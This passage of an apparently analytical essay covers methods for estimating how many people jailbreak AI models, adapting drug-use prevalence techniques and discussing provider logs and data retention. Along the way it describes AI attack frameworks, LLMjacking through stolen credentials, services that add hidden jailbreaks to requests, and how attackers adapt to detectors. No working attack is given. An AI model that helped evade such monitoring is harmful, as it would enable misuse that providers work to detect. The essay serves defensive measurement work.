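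Some of these computers are visible from the internet. Elzer and colleagues cite a search that found nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers and another study that found 152,137 over 362 days. The first figure is a snapshot, while the second includes every server that appeared during the period, even briefly. Neither measures how many people misuse a model, because many of the servers presumably have innocent uses and a careful person's home computer wouldn't appear in either count.

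Attack software is moving in a similar direction. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) describes attackers increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous frameworks in which several AI agents work together. One of these, ARTEX, was released in July 2026, and criminals and spies were using it by late August, according to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026). They ran ARTEX on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An attack that uses such a model leaves nothing in the logs of Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

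Shadowserver, a foundation that scans the internet for security problems, published a partial count in *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026). It found about 4,200 exposed copies of 15 AI attack frameworks on 23 November, up from just under 3,700 the day before. Estimating the total requires knowing what share of copies are exposed. The total would be about 5,250 if that share were 80%, and about 21,000 if it were 20%. Some copies belong to security teams that test systems with permission. Over two weeks, more than 80 addresses running these frameworks also connected to Shadowserver's decoys, so at least some copies were in active use.

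Stolen and resold access is different because the conversations may still appear in a provider's logs, but under the wrong name. *AI Hacking Incidents* includes several cases of "LLMjacking", in which intruders use stolen credentials to run models at someone else's expense. The provider will undercount the actors if a reseller puts 100 customers through one stolen account, and may overcount them if the reseller spreads one customer's requests across 100 stolen accounts.

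Decoys have recorded parts of this trade. Sekoia, a security company, set up a decoy that looked like a server for building AI applications, and an intruder stole its credentials and tried to misuse its AI agent. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a decoy that someone had added to a service offering "free" access to AI models. The decoy then received a real coding session, including the user's files and history. People who use resold access may therefore not know where their requests go, and some may have no harmful purpose.

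Some criminal AI services may add a hidden jailbreak to each customer's request and pass it to a commercial chatbot, while others run a model without restrictions. Customers may not know which they are buying. Their activity counts as jailbreaking only if someone had to get past a safeguard.

| Activity | Is it jailbreaking? | Does it appear in a commercial provider's logs? |
|---|---|---|
| Tricking a commercial chatbot | Yes | Yes |
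| Tricking a downloaded model that still has safeguards | Yes | No |
| Using a downloaded model that no longer refuses | No | No |
| Jailbreaking through a stolen account | Yes | Yes, under the victim's name |
| Using a service that adds a jailbreak to each request | Yes, by the service | Yes, under the service's accounts |
| Using a service built on an unrestricted model | No | No |

A count of jailbreaking can reasonably leave out unrestricted models, since they have no safeguards to defeat. But anyone estimating how much harm people do with AI needs to count misuse of those models separately. Otherwise, a move from commercial chatbots to unrestricted models will look like a drop in harm.

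Suppose 1,000 actors misuse AI in January, all by jailbreaking one provider's chatbot, which has 1 million accounts. By December, 400 of them have switched to unrestricted models, and another 100 people have started misusing such models. The provider correctly measures a fall in prevalence from 0.1% to 0.06%, but the total number of people misusing AI has risen from 1,000 to 1,100.

Researchers could detect the change with the multiplier method if they sampled from everyone who misuses AI, whatever model those people use. If the provider bans 15% of the jailbreakers on its service each month, it bans 150 in January and 90 in December. A representative sample would find that 15% of these people had received a ban in January but only 8.2% in December. Dividing the bans by these shares gives totals of 1,000 and 1,100. If researchers recruited only people who still jailbreak the commercial chatbot,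 the share would stay at 15%, and they would estimate 600 in December.

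## Combining estimates that disagree

Studies of drug users give the best idea of how much the results of these methods might differ, because researchers have counted some of the same groups in several ways.

### Several counts of the same drug users

*Estimating prevalence of injecting drug use* (Hickman, Hope and colleagues, 2006) compared capture-recapture with the multiplier method in three parts of England and in Togliatti, a Russian city. The multiplier method used known counts, including arrests, drug treatment and overdose deaths. The researchers used either a community survey or earlier research to estimate what share of drug users each count covered.

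| Place | Capture-recapture (95% interval) | Multipliers from the survey | Multipliers from earlier research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighton | 2,304 (1,514–3,737) | 200–770 | 390–4,800 |
| Liverpool | 2,910 (2,546–4,977) | 530–1,300 | 1,645–2,800 |
| 12 London boroughs | 16,782 (13,793–21,620) | 2,900–10,600 | 4,650–12,600 |
| Togliatti | 15,039 men (12,696–18,515) | 12,400–91,000 | 12,800–32,000 |

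Hickman and colleagues concluded that researchers should prefer capture-recapture, but they had treated it as the standard from the start, so their comparison can't show how accurate it was. Several of the multiplier estimates must still have been wrong, because they were lower than the number of drug users that another source had already recorded. In England, the survey may have reached too many people who were in contact with services, which would make the totals too low. An estimate of jailbreakers must also be wrong if it is lower than the number a provider has already confirmed.

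A single count can produce different prevalence figures, depending on the population used as the denominator. Platt, Hickman and colleagues (2004) estimated in *The prevalence of injecting drug use in a Russian city* that 20,226 people in Togliatti injected drugs, which was 5.4% of the registered population but 2.7% of a larger total that included migrants.

The methods disagreed even more in Curitiba, a Brazilian city of 1.8 million people. *Assessing Network Scale-up Estimates for Groups Most at Risk of HIV/AIDS* (Salganik, Fazito and colleagues, 2011) estimated the number of heavy drug users there, meaning people who had used illegal drugs other than marijuana more than 25 times in six months.

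| Method | Share of the population | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, 2004 | 0.3% | 0–0.7% |
| Direct question, 2010 | 0.6% | 0–1.6% |
| Multiplier | 0.6% | 0.3–3.2% |
| Network scale-up | 3.3% | 2.7–4.1% |
| Generalised network scale-up | 6.3% | 4.5–8.0% |

The totals ranged from 4,700 to 114,000 people. Salganik and colleagues had reason to think the low figures were too low. Drug users often deny their use and are hard to reach at home. The multiplier estimate used a count of 423 heavy drug users in a free government treatment programme and a separate survey in which 3.7% of heavy drug users were in that programme. Better-off users were probably less likely to use the programme or to join the survey for a small payment, so both sources would tend to miss them.

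*Estimating the Sizes of Populations at High Risk for HIV* attributes the gap largely to this problem. The effect would have to be very large, because if there were really 114,000 heavy drug users, only 0.37% of them were in the programme, a tenth of the 3.7% found in the survey. Chance could explain part of the difference, since the interval for the survey figure ran from 0.7% to 7.8%.

The high figures may also have been overestimates. Respondents may have counted acquaintances who used drugs only occasionally, and some interviewers may have shortened the question to ask about anyone who used drugs. The researchers also tested the simple scale-up method on 20 groups of known size. Most estimates were reasonable, but the method tended to overestimate the size of small groups, and only a quarter of its 95% intervals contained the true figure.

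The direct question and the multiplier gave similar estimates in Curitiba, but this is weak evidence that the estimates were right, because both methods could easily miss the same people. Estimates from a provider's logs and from a survey of jailbreakers could likewise agree because both missed the careful jailbreakers.

### Which estimates can be added or compared

Some disagreements disappear once it is clear whom each estimate covers. Suppose a country has 1 million chatbot users, and providers A and B run the only commercial chatbots. Three invented estimates cover the same month and use the same definition of a jailbreak attempt:

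- A's labelled log samples suggest that 30,000 people tried to jailbreak its chatbot.
- The overlap between A's and B's lists suggests that 38,000 people tried to jailbreak at least one of the two chatbots.
- In a survey of 2,000 chatbot users, 100 say they tried to jailbreak a model, which implies 50,000 people. Of these 100, 66 tried it on A's chatbot, 84 tried it on A's or B's, and 16 tried it only on downloaded models.

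| Figures | What to do with them | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap estimate (38,000) and survey estimate for downloaded models only (8,000) | Add them, giving 46,000 | Nobody belongs to both groups |
| Log estimate (30,000) and survey estimate for A (33,000) | Compare them | They cover the same people |
| Overlap estimate (38,000) and survey estimate for A or B (42,000) | Compare them | They cover the same people |
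| Log estimate (30,000) and overlap estimate (38,000) | Check that the log estimate is no larger | Everyone who targeted A is in both |
| 400,000 jailbreak messages in A's logs and 50,000 people in the survey estimate | Neither | One figure counts messages and the other counts people |

The survey agrees with the other two sources, because its 95% intervals are about 25,000 to 41,000 for A and 33,000 to 51,000 for A or B. The figure for downloaded models is much less certain because it comes from 16 people, and eight careless answers could double it from 4,000 to 8,000. Averaging 30,000, 38,000 and 50,000 would give about 39,000, which doesn't estimate the size of any particular group.

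### Modelling the errors in each source

Averaging can mislead even when two estimates cover the same people. Suppose the estimated number of jailbreakers who targeted A is 30,000 from its logs and 50,000 from a larger survey, each with a standard error of 2,000. The usual weighted average is 40,000, with a 95% interval of about 37,200 to 42,800. Averaging makes the result look more precise than either estimate, even though the two plainly disagree.

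Bayesian evidence synthesis deals with this by modelling how each source might be wrong. The analyst starts with a range of plausible values for the total and for each source's bias, then uses the data to work out which combinations are most likely. For example, a test with planted attacks might suggest that the log audit finds between 50% and 90% of jailbreakers, which puts the total between 33,300 and 60,000. Follow-up interviews might suggest that between 60% and 95% of survey respondents who said "yes" had really attempted a jailbreak, which puts the total between 30,000 and 47,500. Both sources are consistent with a total between 33,300 and 47,500. This simplified version ignores sampling error and treats every value in a range as equally plausible, whereas a full model would weight some values more than others.

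Jones, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the prevalence of problem drug use from drug-related mortality data*, show how much such corrections can matter. They began with a list of 176,329 opioid-dependent people in England whom treatment or criminal justice services knew about in 2008–09. There were 454 deaths from opioid poisoning that year, and the researchers could link 181 of them to people on the list. They used the other 273 to estimate how many opioid-dependent people were missing from it. Their totals allow a simplified version of the calculation:

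1. Linkage relied on initials and dates of birth, and probably found about 79% of deaths among people on the list. About 48 of the 273 unlinked deaths were therefore people on the list, which leaves 225.
2. People on the list died at a rate of about 1.7 per 1,000 a year when they weren't in treatment, or 2.2 after allowing for missed links.
3. If people missing from the list died at the same rate, 225 deaths imply about 103,000 of them.

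The full model, which also allowed for age, sex and region, gave 106,700 missing people and a total of 283,100, or 0.82% of people aged 15 to 64. A simple multiplier had given 1.08%, which fell to 0.96% after allowing for differences in death rates and to 0.82% after also allowing for missed links. The evidence for the 79% figure came from checking how often linkage found deaths that treatment services had recorded.

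A provider could adapt this method by using its confirmed jailbreakers as the list and replacing deaths with attacks that outsiders can observe. The provider would have to assume that confirmed and unconfirmed jailbreakers carry out such attacks equally often.

### Finding conflicts between sources

A second type of event can test an assumption like this. In *Multi-Parameter Estimation of Prevalence (MPEP)*, Markoulidakis, Hickman and colleagues (2026) estimated the prevalence of opioid dependence in Scotland from both overdose deaths and hospital admissions for overdose. For 2022–23, deaths gave 1.29% and admissions gave 1.17%. Publishing only the combined estimate, 1.23%, would have hidden the difference.

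They measured the conflict with a method from *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues, 2013). An analyst divides the evidence into two independent groups, estimates the same quantity from each, and calculates the probability that one estimate is higher than the other. If that probability is close to 0 or 1, the two groups conflict.

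Presanis and colleagues report data on women at prenatal clinics that illustrate such a comparison. About 10.6% of the women were born in sub-Saharan Africa. HIV prevalence was 1.63% in that group and 0.054% among the other women, which implies an overall prevalence of 0.22%. A separate study that tested blood samples from pregnant women found 0.25%. The gap could be due to chance, so these sources don't clearly conflict.

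In Scotland, the conflict measure for 2022–23 was 0.04, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. This result alone is weak evidence of conflict, because Markoulidakis and colleagues tested nine years. If the sources never conflicted and the tests were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one result below 0.05. However, the estimate from deaths was higher in eight of the nine years, which suggests a small but lasting difference. One possible reason is that hospitals are more likely to recognise an opioid overdose in someone who has already had treatment for opioid dependence, so they miss more overdoses among people who aren't on the list.

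When the researchers allowed for bias in the hospital data, the combined estimate moved towards the estimate based on deaths alone. This doesn't show that the death data were more reliable, because the researchers had almost no outside evidence about the size of the bias, and a flexible enough bias term can make almost any two sources agree. *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* (2017) describes an HIV study in Poland that dealt with poorly fitting data by modelling possible biases, without formally measuring which sources conflicted. For jailbreaking, it would be better to publish the separate estimates and the conflict between them before making any correction.

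If estimates still conflict and nobody can explain why, researchers should report them separately. Jones and colleagues argue that averaging models with widely different estimates isn't scientifically justified. An average also doesn't show policymakers what further evidence would resolve the disagreement. Markoulidakis and colleagues plan to examine ambulance records, which could help show whether the data on deaths or admissions are misleading.

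### The methods compared

This table lists the likely errors if jailbreakers are trying to hide. Several methods can give estimates that are too high or too low, depending on which assumption fails.

| Method | What it estimates | What it misses | Likely error | Data needed and who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | Posted prompts and the accounts that post them | People who copy prompts or share them privately | Too low as a measure of jailbreaking | Archives, held by platforms and researchers |
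| Labelled log samples | Jailbreaks on one service | Other services, downloaded models and jailbreaks that reviewers don't recognise | Too low if reviewers miss cases, too high if they label harmless chats as jailbreaks | Logs and labels, held by the provider |
| Planted attacks | Jailbreaks that a detector missed | Traffic without planted attacks | Too low if real attacks are harder to detect | Test results and confirmed cases, held by the provider |
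| Red-team findings | Techniques that nobody has found yet | Techniques that the judge can't recognise | Too low if private groups use different techniques | Classified findings, held by providers and contest organisers |
| Overlap of lists | Actors whom the lists could include | Actors whom no list could include | Too low if the same people are easy to catch everywhere, too high if matches are missing | Lists from several providers |
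| Repeat sightings | Actors whom one provider could catch | Actors who can't trigger its detector | Too low if some are harder to catch, too high after bans | Dated case records, held by the provider |
| Coded contacts | Members of connected groups | Loners and separate groups | Too low if friends recruit friends, too high if people use several names | Interviews by independent researchers |
| Network scale-up | Jailbreakers, from reports by people who know them | People who tell nobody | Too low without a correction for secrecy, too high with false reports | A general survey and interviews with jailbreakers |
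| Direct survey | People who admit jailbreaking | People who refuse or lie | Too low for serious misuse, too high if careless answers outnumber real ones | Answers collected by researchers |
| Indirect survey | People who jailbreak, without individual admissions | People who refuse or ignore the instructions | Often too high for rare behaviour | Answers from a large sample |
| Multiplier | Everyone the survey sample represents | People who would never join the sample | Too low if the sample has too many banned users | A provider's count and an outside survey |
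| Decoys and incident reports | Attacks that somebody notices | Harmless jailbreaks and unnoticed attacks | Too low for attacks, and no reliable conversion to jailbreaks | Records held by security companies and researchers |

### Trends and levels

A method that always misses the same share of jailbreakers can still measure percentage change correctly. If a provider catches 20% of them every year, it will catch 400 when there are 2,000 and 500 when there are 2,500. Both counts are far too low, but the 25% rise between them is correct.

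| What happens in the second year | Count in year 1 | Count in year 2 | Apparent change | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector still catches 20% | 400 | 500 | +25% | +25% |
| A new detector catches 30% | 400 | 600 | +50% | None |
| Attackers adapt and the detector catches 15% | 400 | 375 | −6% | +25% |
| The detector still catches 20%, and each count includes 400 false cases | 800 | 900 | +12.5% | +25% |

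The last row shows that a stable error can still distort the percentage change. Missing a constant share of cases doesn't affect it, but adding a constant number of false cases makes it look smaller.

The Scottish estimates show that sources can give different levels but the same trend. Between 2020–21 and 2022–23, estimated prevalence fell from 1.40% to 1.29% based on deaths, and from 1.34% to 1.17% based on hospital admissions. But both estimates used the same list of people who had received treatment, so a change in who was on it could have affected both. The gap between the estimates also doubled, so the bias in at least one of them may have changed.

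Attackers are likely to make a series less stable. When a provider bans accounts, the people who remain are increasingly those its detector can't catch, and bans help everyone else learn what to avoid. The count may then fall because the detector is missing a larger share of jailbreaks. A provider could reduce this problem by keeping a separate detector only for measurement. If it never used that detector to block prompts or ban accounts, attackers would get no direct feedback from it. The provider would still have to act if it found someone planning serious harm, so the separation couldn't be complete.

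A provider that updates its detector can run both versions on the same traffic and use the results to adjust its earlier counts. If the old version finds 400 cases and the new one finds 600, the provider can multiply the earlier counts by 1.5. But this ratio will be wrong for earlier years if the new version is especially good at catching recent methods.

When a forum closes, as r/ChatGPTJailbreak did, researchers usually can't measure the old and new venues side by side, so they should mark a break in the time series. Following several venues from the start would also make researchers less dependent on any one venue.

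Publishing counts of jailbreak bans by detection method would help to show whether a rise came from a new detector. Anthropic already breaks down its reports of child sexual abuse material this way. In the first half of 2026, it made 12,614 reports after matching files to known material and 2,018 after a classifier identified new material.

### What a provider can do alone

A provider can label log samples, plant attacks and analyse repeat sightings without outside help if it keeps the necessary data. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days for its API, which lets other software use its models. Customers approved for zero data retention can have their prompts and responses left out of these logs.

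Some jailbreaks are hard to detect without stored conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Since 9 June 2026, the company has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for business customers who previously had zero retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) instead previews Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for risks across several interactions while preserving zero retention. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal.

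Such signals could help stop attacks, but estimating prevalence also requires reading unflagged conversations. Anthropic keeps its safety classifier's results even for customers with zero-retention agreements, but nobody can tell from a result alone whether the classifier was right.

Under the 30-day policy, Anthropic staff can't read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read one in some cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it. To estimate prevalence, the reviewers would also need permission to read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

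Where such audits are allowed, a provider could label a random sample within the 30 days, delete the text, and keep the labels, detector scores and sampling weights. That would preserve the estimate and its interval, but the provider could not later run a new detector on the old conversations. To count repeat sightings over a year, the provider would also need a coded record of the weeks when it caught each actor.

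Anthropic keeps flagged conversations from its commercial products for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven, but this archive can't replace a random sample.

### What needs other organisations

Providers have to cooperate to compare lists, and sometimes even to cover one company's models. *API and data retention* explains that when customers use Anthropic's most capable models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the retained data stay with the cloud company. Eligible customers can also use these models under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the safety data in the customer's own storage. A complete estimate would therefore need results from cloud companies and customers, who could run the same audit on their own data and share only the counts.

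Outsiders can run surveys, set up decoys and collect public posts without a provider's permission. For a multiplier estimate, they also need a provider's count of the actors it banned for jailbreaking.

Data access laws help only a little. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data to study certain risks, but only from services the European Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines. Anthropic's reports on moderation and complaints under the same law cover only certain features of Claude.ai.

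Legally required incident reports are also a poor source for counting jailbreaks. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Both laws define incidents mainly by severe harm or risk, so most jailbreaks wouldn't qualify.

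Providers could publish much more without releasing conversations. Public Health Scotland publishes data from the opioid study but leaves out the regional breakdown because some counts are very small. A provider could similarly publish monthly totals of conversations, flags, labelled samples and confirmed jailbreaks for each version of its detector, and combine any categories small enough to identify someone. Outsiders could then recalculate the provider's estimate and test other assumptions about the jailbreaks it missed.
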